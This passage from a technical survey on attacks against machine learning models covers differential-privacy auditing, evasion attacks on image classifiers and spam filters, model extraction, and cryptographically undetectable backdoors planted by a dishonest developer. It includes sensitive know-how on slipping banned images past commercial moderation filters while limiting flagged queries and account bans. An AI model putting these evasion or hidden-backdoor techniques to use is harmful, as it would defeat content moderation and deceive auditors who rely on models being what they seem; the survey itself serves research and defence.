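No better bound is possible in general. An algorithm that publishes a single yes-or-no record, truthfully 73% of the time and falsely otherwise, satisfies the definition with ε = 1 and gives the adversary exactly the advantage in the table. At ε = 8, the bound is practically worthless, although developers often use values that large to keep their models accurate.

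The game above swaps one record for another, but most of the experiments below add or remove one. Both conventions are common, and the same algorithm can have a different ε under each.

### Five games on one map

Salem and colleagues compared this game with four others: membership inference, attribute inference, reconstruction and property inference. In reconstruction, the adversary knows every training record except one and tries to recover the missing one. In property inference, the adversary tries to learn a fact about the population that the data came from, such as the proportion of women. For every ordered pair of games, Salem and colleagues established whether resistance to the first attack implies resistance to the second.

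The reductions they proved or collected come with explicit constants:

| An attack on | gives an attack on | with advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Membership, advantage A | Differential privacy | A |
| Attributes, advantage A | Membership | A |
| Membership, advantage A | An attribute with m possible values | A/m |
| Membership, advantage A | Reconstruction, with N possible records | A/N |
| Reconstruction, success rate γ of at least 1/2 | Differential privacy | at least 2α(γ − 1/2) |

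In the last row, α is a lower limit on the chance that two candidate records differ enough to be told apart using the reconstruction.

The first row holds because the adversary in the distinguishing game can act like a weaker one by drawing all the records at random, as the challenger would in the membership game, and passing the model to the membership attack. For the third row, the adversary guesses the missing attribute at random and uses the membership attack to test whether the completed record was in the training set. The factor 1/m is the probability that the guess is right. This reduction requires that the known part and the attribute together determine the whole record.

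These proofs reduce the amount of testing a developer needs to do. If training satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no membership or attribute attack, including those not yet invented, can have an advantage above 0.46. Conversely, a membership attack with advantage 0.6 proves that a claim of ε = 1 is false.

A reduction with a small constant gives a much weaker guarantee. Suppose a company shows that no attack on an attribute with 100 possible values has an advantage above 0.01. The third row then limits the advantage of membership attacks to 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is no limit. The fourth row is weaker still, because a record of 30 yes-or-no answers has about a billion possible values, so a perfect membership attack yields a reconstruction advantage of about one in a billion. Salem and colleagues warn that the usual intuition, that a reduction makes one game about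 as easy to win as another, can mislead when the constant is far below 1.

The last row has a different weakness. If α is close to 1, a reconstruction attack that succeeds 90% of the time gives a distinguishing advantage of 0.8. One that succeeds half the time gives nothing, although recovering half of all targeted records would be a disaster. (Balle and colleagues had already proved more directly that differential privacy limits reconstruction.)

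### What the reductions leave out

Resistance to membership inference does not imply resistance to reconstruction. Salem and colleagues proved this with a simple model that outputs the sum of its training records, each of which is a random bit. With 10,000 records, the sum typically varies by about 50 between training sets, and a single record changes it by at most 1. The membership adversary's advantage is therefore at most 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The reconstruction adversary knows the other 9,999 bits, so it can always recover the last one by subtracting them from the sum. The same subtraction wins the distinguishing game with advantage 1.

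The two results differ because the membership adversary knows only the distribution of the data, while the reconstruction adversary knows nearly all the data. Salem and colleagues gave a membership adversary the other records and both candidates, which let them turn a reconstruction attack with success rate γ into a membership attack with advantage at least 2γ − 1.

Property inference has no reduction to or from any of the other games. In the same example, suppose the adversary wants to know whether 30% or 70% of the population has a 1. The totals will be near 3,000 or near 7,000, which reveals the answer. Adding enough noise for differential privacy doesn't prevent this inference. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 10, regardless of the number of records. That is enough to hide one person's bit but not a difference of 4,000. Conversely,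 a "model" that publishes every training record with one field deleted may reveal nothing about that field's distribution, but it fully reveals membership.

Ateniese and colleagues described a differentially private classifier of network traffic that still revealed whether its training data included traffic from Google.com. Salem and colleagues consider that demonstration informal because it relied on visible differences between just two models, but they cite later, more convincing evidence from neural networks.

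### The mixture game

An attack described as membership inference is sometimes partly property inference. Humphries and colleagues studied a game that can be illustrated with several hospitals. The challenger secretly picks one hospital and trains a model on its patients' records. The adversary then receives either a record from the training set or a record from a different hospital, and must say which kind it received. The adversary knows what each hospital's patients are like, but not which hospital supplied the training data.

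Salem and colleagues proved that the adversary's advantage is at most the largest membership advantage for any one hospital plus the largest property-inference advantage for any pair of hospitals. Their proof uses a middle game that replaces the training record with a fresh record from the same hospital.

1. The original game and the middle game differ only in whether the record comes from the training set or is a new patient of the same hospital. Telling these apart is ordinary membership inference.
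2. In the middle game, the adversary has to decide whether the record and the training data came from the same hospital. The challenger could equally well draw the record first and then train on data from that hospital or another one. The adversary would then be guessing which hospital the training data came from, which is property inference.

If the membership advantage is at most 0.05 and the property-inference advantage is at most 0.6, the total advantage is at most 0.65. Differential privacy limits only the membership advantage, so an attacker could do much better in this game than the differential privacy formula seems to allow, even though the guarantee still holds.

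### Testing the guarantee with real attackers

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a small batch of records and calculates a gradient for each one, the change to the parameters that would reduce the model's loss on that record fastest. DP-SGD shortens any gradient above a fixed length, averages the gradients in the batch and adds random noise before updating the model.

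Each training step leaks a little information about the data, and the proof must add up the leakage over all steps. Simple addition gives values of ε above 10,000 for accurate networks. A better accounting method from 2016 gave proven values below 10 for the same algorithm, so some researchers hoped that further analysis would prove even lower values for existing models. They had some reason to, because the proof allows for an attacker who sees the model after every step and can supply gradients directly, while most companies release only the final model. But for deep networks, nobody knew how to use this more limited access in a proof.

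An audit approaches the question from the other side. The auditor plays the distinguishing game many times against the real training algorithm, as *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes, and measures how often an attack succeeds. Differential privacy requires the true positive rate to be at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. The measured rates therefore give a lower bound on ε:

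ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ)/(false positive rate))

The auditor estimates each rate cautiously to allow for chance. If the resulting bound exceeds the developer's claimed value, the proof or the code probably contains an error. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026) stresses that an audit that yields a low bound never certifies privacy, since another attack might have worked.

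Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, audited DP-SGD with six increasingly powerful attackers.

| Attacker | What it sees | What it controls | Measured ε | Proven ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Scores from the final model | Nothing; the extra record is random | 0.31 (CIFAR-10) | 4 |
| Static poisoning | The final model | One crafted record | About a tenth of the proven value | 1 to 10 |
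| Intermediate models | The model after every step | One crafted record | 0.25 (Purchase) | 2 |
| Adaptive poisoning | The model after every step | A new crafted record at each step | 0.37 (Purchase) | 2 |
| Gradient attack | The model after every step | One gradient at each step | 0.3 | 1 |
| Dataset attack | The model after every step | One gradient, all the data and the training settings | 3.6 | 4 |

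With API access, the attack flagged 1.7% of models trained with the extra record and 0.2% of those trained without it. Those rates alone imply ε ≈ 2.1, but they are based on so few successes that the cautious estimate was only 0.31. With 1,000 trials, even a perfect attack could not have shown an ε above 5.60.

The dataset attack succeeded by removing everything that might obscure the extra gradient. The attacker chose data that the untrained model already labelled perfectly, so the other records had no effect, and set the learning rate to zero, so the model's parameters never changed. Training this way would not produce a useful model, but the guarantee covers every dataset and every choice of settings, so the attack was a valid test of it.

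### What a gap can mean

A measured value of 0.31 could fall so far below a proven value of 4 for several reasons. The attack may be weak, in which case a better attack with the same access would come closer to 4. The proof may be loose, so that no attacker could reach 4 even with every permission in the game. Or the proof may be tight for an attacker with full permissions, and an API may withhold most of the information such an attacker would use.

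The dataset attack makes a loose proof unlikely, because an attacker with full permissions reached 3.6. Theoretical work also implies that the bound is tight in the worst case. The attack doesn't show whether a company's API protects anyone, though. Better attacks can shrink the gap, but if they stop improving, researchers may only have run out of ideas. Showing that the restriction itself protects people would require a proof that covers only attackers with that restriction. Nasr and colleagues note that such a proof exists for convex models, a simpler class in which training can't get stuck in misleading low points, but not for deep networks.

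Giving an attacker new access also shows something different from finding a better attack with the same access. In the 2021 experiments, seeing every intermediate model helped only slightly when the attacker had one fixed record, but it helped more when the attacker could change the record at each step. The benefit of seeing more can therefore depend on what else the attacker controls, which a single scale from black-box to white-box does not capture.

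### Cheaper audits and their statistics

Most developers cannot train a model thousands of times. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of training runs needed for an audit to two, for an attacker who sees every update. Each update supplies an observation, and a theorem about combining steps turns these observations into a privacy estimate for the whole run. The paper reported tight estimates on ordinary data sets, so the attacker no longer needed to choose all the data. The audits also found bugs in privacy software that earlier audits had missed.

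Much of the improvement came from assuming that the noise is Gaussian. Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 16%. The general formula gives ε ≥ 1.1. If the attack's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the same rates mean the curves are one standard deviation apart, which corresponds to ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This assumption lets the auditor infer how rare outcomes behave without observing any. The noise in DP-SGD is Gaussian, but *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) gives counterexamples where this kind of extrapolation isn't formally valid.

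*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that requires training the model only once. The auditor tosses a coin for each of many test records, called canaries, to decide whether it goes into the training set. After training, the auditor guesses "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest. The canaries' scores aren't independent, because they all affect the same model, but the method accounts for this. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker can get at most 73 of 100 guesses right on average, so 85 correct guesses would be strong evidence that ε is above 1.

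Many of these audits had a statistical flaw. Auditors often tried many thresholds for saying "member" and reported the one with the highest lower bound, but calculated the confidence level as if they had chosen the threshold in advance. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, simulated 10,000 audits of a mechanism whose true privacy level they knew. The supposed 95% lower bounds were too high in up to 19% of cases instead of 5%, so an auditor using this method could wrongly accuse a sound program of violating its guarantee.

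Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the main audits and recalculated the bounds with valid methods, for example by choosing the threshold on one part of the results and measuring on the rest. These are their figures for training with a proven ε of 4:

| Audit | What the attacker sees and controls | Original method | Best valid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Final model; one crafted record | 0.69 | 0.88 |
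| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Final model; crafted starting parameters | 3.47 | 2.74 |
| Cebere and colleagues | Final model and starting parameters; a gradient at every step | 3.31 | 3.01 |
| Nasr and colleagues (2023) | Every update | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Internal access; many canaries in one run | 2.69 | 2.13 |

The first audit already used a valid method, and a more efficient one improved its bound. For the audits with the flaw, the bounds fell by 5% to 93%. The largest fall was in the 2023 audit at a proven ε of 1, where the measured value went from 0.54 to 0.04. Some of this is overcorrection, since the valid methods gave bounds that were too high in fewer than 1% of the simulated audits, when 5% would have been acceptable. The audits also used different data sets and numbers of runs, so the table doesn't rank kinds of access or show that seeing every update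 makes an attacker weaker.

### Does hiding the intermediate models help?

Early audits of attackers who see only the final model found very little leakage, as in the first row of the table. Annamalai and De Cristofaro got much closer to the proven bound by also letting the attacker choose the model's starting parameters. At a proven ε of 10, the corrected measurement was 8.06. An attacker can therefore learn nearly as much as the proof allows without seeing any intermediate model, if training starts from parameters chosen to help the attack.

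Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, found that hiding the intermediate models gives no extra privacy if the attacker can insert a crafted gradient at every step. For example, suppose the attacker's gradient adds 1 to a parameter at each of 100 steps, and each step also adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 10. The noise's standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the final parameter has shifted by 100 with a noise standard deviation of 100, which is a shift of one standard deviation. An attacker who watches every step gets 100 observations, each shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation. Together these combine to √100 × 0.1 = 1 standard deviation, so the intermediate models add no evidence beyond what the final model contains.

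This calculation assumes that the push doesn't change the other records' gradients. In ordinary training it does, because every change to the model changes all later gradients. The attacker's record is also usually in only some batches. When Cebere and colleagues inserted the crafted gradient at only some steps, the audit reached the proven bound only with a large enough batch and a loss function designed to help the attacker. They concluded that better proofs may be possible in some of the remaining cases.

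*It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a loss function for which the existing privacy bound is tight even if the attacker sees only the final model, so no better bound can hold for every loss function. Hiding the intermediate models may still protect people in ordinary training, but a proof of that would have to exclude such loss functions explicitly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes that tight audits of the final model typically use artificial data sets that can ruin the model's usefulness or don't correspond to a realistic attack.

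The term "black-box" is used inconsistently here too. *It's Our Loss* notes that researchers often use it when the attacker sees only the final model, even though the attacker may have all of that model's parameters. In the 2021 experiments, it meant access through an API. Modi and colleagues avoid "black-box" and "white-box", and state separately whether the attacker sees the intermediate models and whether it can choose gradients or only training records.

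### Lower measurements with the same proof

Modi and colleagues also showed how far a measured ε can fall while the proven value stays the same. They changed DP-SGD so that it regularly discards the records with the largest gradients in each class. This does not weaken the guarantee if each record's score depends only on that record and the current model. For example, suppose one data set has records with scores 9, 5 and 3, and its neighbour has only 5 and 3. Discarding the top record from each leaves 5 and 3 in one and 3 in the other. The two sets still differ by one record, so the original proof applies.

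Three attacks with crafted records on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, gave measured ε values of 3.03, 2.45 and 3.46 without the filter, where the proven ε was 10. With the filter, the measured values were 0, 0.69 and 0, and test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Modi and colleagues then tried to design a record that would escape the filter. Their best records lasted an average of about 17 of the 100 passes over the data before the filter removed them.

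Attackers who could choose gradients did much better. One attack used 500 copies of a gradient just small enough to avoid removal, and the measured value was 27.26 with or without the filter. This figure describes the whole group of copies, so it can exceed the proven bound for one record. Another attack used two groups of gradients that pushed the model in opposite directions and largely cancelled out. The filter removed one group, which exposed the other and raised the measured value from 4.43 to 27.26. A company can prevent both attacks by calculating all gradients itself, but not in federated learning, where participants train on their own devices and send in updates.

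The low measurements against crafted records are encouraging but hard to interpret. Audits use unusual records because models tend to memorize them, but the filter is designed to discard them. A value near zero may therefore mean that the audit has lost its most sensitive test, while an ordinary record that stays in training could still leak. Modi and colleagues checked for this and found no other records exposed at a rate close to that of a canary without the filter. They acknowledge that either the filtered algorithm is more private than its proof shows or auditors need better attacks.

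## Misleading image classifiers with scores, top-k lists or labels

Membership inference leaves the model's answers alone. In evasion, the attacker wants a wrong answer. A spammer wants a filter to pass a message, for example, or a user wants a website to accept a banned picture. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, usually only slightly, so that the model misclassifies it. The attack can be written as a game:

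1. The challenger trains a classifier f and chooses an input x that f classifies correctly.
2. The adversary receives x, a size limit ε and an oracle for f.
3. The adversary returns an input x′. It wins if x′ differs from x by at most ε and f misclassifies x′.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it output one particular class. For images, ε usually limits either the largest change to any pixel value or the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common per-pixel limit is 16/255, which is 16 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. The rules assume that a change this small never alters what the picture shows.

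The baseline is the success rate an attacker could reach by changing the input without using the oracle's answers, since there is no hidden bit to guess. This baseline can be high. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) ran an untargeted attack whose first query is the image with random noise added, and about 35% of the images already fooled the model on that query. An untargeted success rate of 40% would therefore be weak evidence that the oracle had helped.

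### Cheap messages that pass a spam filter

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries an attacker needs to evade a classifier it does not know perfectly. Earlier work on evasion had assumed perfect knowledge. Their adversary can submit any message to a filter and learn whether it is blocked. It starts with one blocked message and one that passes, and has a cost function that measures how much each change weakens the sales pitch. It succeeds if it finds a passing message whose cost is close to the lowest possible, using a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem.

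Many spam filters are linear, meaning they multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a filter blocks anything with 3a + b above 10, and the spammer's ideal message has a = 3 and b = 4, for a total of 13. Each unit of change carries a penalty of 2 for a and 1 for b. Lowering a by 1 brings the total down to 10 with a penalty of 2, while lowering b by 3 does the same with a penalty of 3. The spammer can always minimize the penalty by changing only the feature with the highest weight relative to its penalty per unit.

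The spammer doesn't know the weights, but can measure them by finding a message just under the threshold and checking how far each feature has to move before the verdict changes. A feature with three times the weight needs to move only a third as far. Binary search halves the remaining range with each query, so ten queries locate the crossing point to within a thousandth of the range. Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets as close to the smallest change that evades the filter as the attacker likes.

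Features that record only whether a word is present are harder for the attacker, who can't change them gradually. Deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. But the attacker doesn't need to know this about every word. If all changes count equally, a simple procedure finds a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from the message that passes and keeps undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the filter still passes the result.

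*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) gives efficient evasion algorithms for a family of classifiers that attackers generally can't reverse engineer efficiently. So proving that nobody can extract a model from its labels would not prove that the model resists evasion.

Lowd and Meek also tried the word-based attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the attack needed a median of 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With only the 1,000 most common words, it needed 25,000 and 10,000. It never made more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes to a message. These figures leave out the 16% and 28% of runs in which the attack never found a single word that changed the verdict.

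### What each kind of answer is worth

Someone who has a model's parameters can calculate the gradient of its loss with respect to the input, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the answer. The simplest attack moves every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the loss. This works because small effects add up across many pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. If moving each value by one brightness step lowers the logit of the right class by 0.0001 relative to another class, moving all of them lowers it by 15, which is enough to make a classifier that was nearly certain of the right class confidently choose the wrong one.

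An attacker who sees only the scores can estimate the gradient by changing one value in the image at a time and observing how the scores change, but this takes about 150,000 queries per step. Later attacks change many values at once in random directions, or don't estimate gradients at all. The Square Attack changes a randomly chosen square of the image and keeps the change if the scores move closer to a misclassification. In one comparison by Suya and colleagues, it succeeded on every image with an average of 2,317 queries.

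Services with thousands of classes often return only the k highest scores. This makes little difference to an untargeted attack, because the right class stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds. But if a targeted attacker wants the model to label a truck as a fox, "fox" probably isn't on the list, so the attacker has no score to improve. An attack by Ilyas and colleagues therefore starts from a picture of a fox and gradually makes it more like the truck, while checking that "fox" stays on the list.

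With hard labels, most small changes have no visible effect, and the attacker learns something only near the boundary between two classes. A typical attack starts with a misclassified picture and uses binary search along the line to the original to find the boundary. It then tries small random changes of direction to see which ones bring the boundary closer to the original, and repeats. (Label-only membership inference uses a similar search.)

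The original Boundary Attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, compared it with its successors on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their target was probably less strict, since the Boundary Attack needed far fewer queries in their tests.

| Label-only attack | Limit on the change | Median queries |
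|---|---|---|
| OPT | Euclidean length 10 | 9,731 |
| Boundary | Euclidean length 10 | 4,555 |
| Sign-OPT | Euclidean length 10 | 2,873 |
| HopSkipJump | Euclidean length 10 | 1,752 |
| HopSkipJump | 8/255 per pixel value | 3,591 |
| RayS | 8/255 per pixel value | 328 |

*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) puts the total improvement since the Boundary Attack at one to three orders of magnitude, the same range Debenedetti and colleagues gave two years earlier. Its own method reduces the cost of the queries instead of their number.

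A small addition to the interface can save an attacker more queries than years of better algorithms. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) studies classifiers that may decline to answer. Declining near the boundary is a good defence against someone who already knows the classifier, but it reveals to anyone who doesn't that the boundary is close, much as the server in Bleichenbacher's attack revealed valid padding through its error messages. If a classifier does this, the number of queries needed to map the boundary to within an error ε grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, which for an error of 0.001 means a factor of about 7 instead of 1,000. In experiments, an interface that returned a counterfactual (an example of what would have changed the decision) let attackers map the boundary with up to 200 times fewer queries than a published label-only method.

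Some attackers can't query the model before they act. They can still build an adversarial example for their own model, called a surrogate, and hope it transfers to the target. This works surprisingly often, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Suya and colleagues found that researchers had underestimated some of these attacks by stopping them too early. One targeted attack's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran longer. The attacker has no good way to know when to stop, because the examples fool the surrogates almost immediately and keep getting better against the target long afterwards.

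### Settings that share the label "black-box"

Suya and colleagues classified 164 published attacks on image classifiers, all of which count as black-box. They sorted them by four properties of the attacker's situation:

| Property | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Interactive queries | None, or as many as the service allows |
| Feedback | Label only, top-k scores, or all scores |
| Quality of the attacker's own data | No overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap with the target's training distribution |
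| Quantity of that data | Too little to train a useful model, or enough |

Feedback matters only if the attacker can make queries, so there are 24 combinations, and half of them had no published attack. These included every case where the attacker has plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's training data, although Suya and colleagues think this is perhaps the most realistic situation. Only one of the 164 attacks was designed for top-k scores, which many commercial services return.

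An attacker with no data may still be able to download a model that someone else trained on similar data, and so benefit from data they have never seen. In their classification of attacks, Suya and colleagues therefore record separately whether an attack uses such a model.

To find out whether the top-k gap was easy to fill, they adapted the Square Attack to a service that returns only the top class and its score. In targeted attacks limited to 100,000 queries, the adapted attack clearly beat the one by Ilyas and colleagues. But SignFlip, which uses only labels, beat the adapted attack at most query counts.

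The score can't have made the task harder, because an attacker can always ignore it. The experiment shows that the known top-k attacks are poor, so their low success rates aren't evidence that returning one score is safe.

With 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks using all the scores almost always succeeded. A claim that a model "resists black-box attacks" could refer to either setting.

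The attacker's own resources can matter as much as the feedback. An earlier paper had presented ODS-RGF, an attack that uses surrogate models, as an improvement on the Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates in a simple way, by trying a transfer attack first and then running the Square Attack on the images where the transfer failed. This reduced the Square Attack's average number of queries from 2,317 to 117, compared with 1,242 for ODS-RGF. Both attacks query the same oracle, so a game that lists only the oracles would not capture the difference. The game can easily include it if the challenger also gives the adversary some surrogate models or a number of samples from a stated distribution.

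### Queries that get the attacker banned

A query budget treats all queries alike, but many real attackers care much more about some queries than others. Someone who uploads a thousand holiday photos to a social network attracts little attention, whereas someone who uploads ten pictures that the filter recognizes as pornographic may lose the account. Debenedetti and colleagues call a query flagged if the filter classifies it as banned content, and propose measuring an attack by

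cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag)

The existing attacks did badly by this measure, with between 50% and 84% of their queries flagged. This is partly because they use binary search, where each query tests the middle of the remaining range, so about half the queries land on the banned side of the boundary.

Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With only one egg, the safe method is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. Similarly, an attacker can start from a harmless picture and move towards the banned one in small steps until the filter objects, which costs just one flag. With two eggs, it's possible to take large steps until the first egg breaks, then go back and take small ones. For a range divided into 1,000 steps, and a base cost of 1 per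 query, the costs are roughly as follows:

| Search | Queries | Flags | Cost if a flag costs 100 | Cost if a flag costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 10 | 5 | 510 | 50,010 |
| Large steps, then small ones | Up to 63 | 2 | 263 | 20,063 |
| Small steps only | Up to 1,000 | 1 | 1,100 | 11,000 |

The best attack therefore depends on how much more a flagged query costs than an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that it costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. With small steps, OPT, one of the oldest and least efficient label-only attacks, raises fewer flags than the ordinary HopSkipJump (686 against 953), because most of its queries measure distances, where small steps reduce flags. But it needs well over a million queries in total, so it is cheaper overall only if a flagged query costs more than about 6,000 times as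 much as an ordinary one. The HopSkipJump variant with the fewest flags cut them by less than half but needed hundreds of times as many queries.

They also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The ordinary version made 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. The careful version made 311, of which it flagged 79. Meta's rules at the time restricted an account after seven violations. On a site with this detector and those rules, the attacker would have needed about 25 accounts for the ordinary version and 12 for the careful one.

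This test showed another difference between the formal oracle and a real service. The oracle accepts any number between 0 and 1 as a pixel value, but the commercial detector accepted only whole brightness steps of 1/255. RayS normally measures distances more finely than that, to within 0.001, or about a quarter of a step. With coarser measurements, the attack needed changes of 32/255, which were visible but didn't hide what the pictures showed.

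A game can handle both problems. The challenger can reject inputs that the service would reject, keep a second counter for flagged queries, and stop answering when that counter reaches seven. Choosing the numbers is harder, since companies rarely publish their moderation rules in detail and attackers can buy more accounts. *Rewriting the Budget* lets a flagged query count as any number of unflagged ones and adapts the search to that number, so it doesn't have to fix one. Transfer attacks send the target no test queries, so they raise no flags while the attacker prepares, which may make them attractive even where they succeed less often.

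### Backdoors that no set of queries can reveal

All the attacks so far involve an honest developer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, considered a dishonest one. A bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing a few unimportant digits. The bank then hires an auditor, whose task is another guessing game:

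1. The challenger tosses a fair coin and trains the model either honestly or with the backdoor.
2. The auditor receives access to the model.
3. The auditor guesses which kind of model it is.

The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time auditor has more than a negligible advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues defined undetectability separately for a black-box auditor, a white-box auditor and a much weaker auditor who sees only statistics such as the average error.

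The black-box construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The backdoored model treats part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the message specifies; otherwise, it gives the same answer as the model without the backdoor.

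An auditor limited to queries sees a difference only if a query contains a valid signature, so any auditor who could win the game could also forge signatures. The proof works for every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). Almost all of cryptography depends on this assumption. Running more tests helps the bank only if it can run enough of them to break the signature scheme.

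A white-box auditor might discover this backdoor by reading the weights and noticing that the network checks signatures. But finding the backdoor wouldn't let the auditor use it, since the model contains only the public key.

Goldwasser and colleagues needed a particular kind of model, a random Fourier features network, to fool a white-box auditor as well. This network has one hidden layer of cosine functions whose weights are drawn at random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest company follows this procedure on the bank's unaltered data, but draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution, which gives them a hidden regularity in the direction of a secret vector. Adding that vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and so reverses the model's decision.

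| | Auditor who can only make queries | Auditor who sees every weight |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any | Networks with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| Anyone who sees a backdoored input | Can't make new ones | Can work out the key by comparing it with the original |

Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor, under a different hardness assumption, for networks that use ReLU, which is more common than the cosine. The white-box results are still much narrower than the black-box one. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proofs need weights from a known random distribution to define what an honest model looks like. The weights of an ordinary pre-trained model don't have a known distribution.

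Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker without the cosine backdoor's key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the backdoor may add little. Their own construction works for deep networks and hides the backdoor, up to a small error, even from an auditor with unlimited computing power. It requires a first layer of fixed random weights and restricts how much the later layers can stretch or shrink differences. Its key lets the owner make a large change to an input while the output stays almost the same, whereas the cosine backdoor's key lets the owner reverse the output with a small change.

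What the dishonest party can tamper with also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered an attacker who can install a backdoor only through the labels of some training examples. If training can install a secret rule for triggers from labelled examples, a defender with full access to the model and equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. The company in the loan example avoids this problem because it controls the random numbers. Kaneko's result assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers, and collecting them may be the hardest part in practice.

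These backdoors also limit what testing a model in the evasion game can show. Suppose a training method guarantees that its models have no adversarial examples. A dishonest company could use the signature construction to deliver a model that looks the same under queries as one trained that way, but in which every input has an adversarial example that only the company can find. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could instead demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training algorithm. For the white-box backdoor, that proof isn't enough unless the bank also supplies the random numbers used in training or verifies their source.

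## Recovering a small network from exact outputs or from labels

An attacker who had an image classifier's parameters could calculate its gradients and decision boundary without querying it. Model extraction is the attempt to get the parameters, or a model that behaves the same way, by querying the original. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) gives other motives: companies treat accurate models as trade secrets, training them is expensive, and someone who has the parameters can sometimes reconstruct private training data.

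### The extraction game

1. The challenger trains a network f and tells the adversary its architecture, meaning the number of layers and the number of neurons in each.
2. The adversary sends inputs of its choice to an oracle, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. The oracle returns f's output or some part of it.
3. The adversary returns a network g, and wins if g is close enough to f.

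Researchers disagree about how closely the recovered network g must match the original f. Task accuracy requires only that g do the same job well, such as reading handwritten digits, while fidelity requires g to reproduce f's outputs, including its mistakes. Carlini and colleagues call two models (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the outputs may differ by more than 0.001 on at most one input in a billion.

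The most ambitious goal is to recover the parameters themselves. This is possible only up to symmetries, which are changes to the parameters that leave the function the same. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes no output. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) therefore defines the goal as finding any parameters that give the same output as the original on every input.

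The baseline for this game is the score of the best copy an adversary could make without the oracle. If the score is task accuracy, the baseline can be very high, since anyone can download a collection of handwritten digits and train a good digit classifier. It is practically zero if the copy has to match a particular network's outputs to seven decimal places.

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues argued that extracting a network's parameters is a codebreaking problem. The parameters correspond to a secret key, and querying the network corresponds to a chosen-plaintext attack. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, while machine learning engineers design networks to be accurate, so it would be very surprising if networks resisted them.

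### Learning by asking

Learning theorists studied this game long before anyone sold predictions. Dana Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) considered a learner who tries to identify an unknown set by asking questions. In a "membership query", the learner asks whether a given item is in the set. For example, if the set contains every message that a filter blocks, the learner asks whether the filter blocks a particular message. The term does not refer to membership in a training set.

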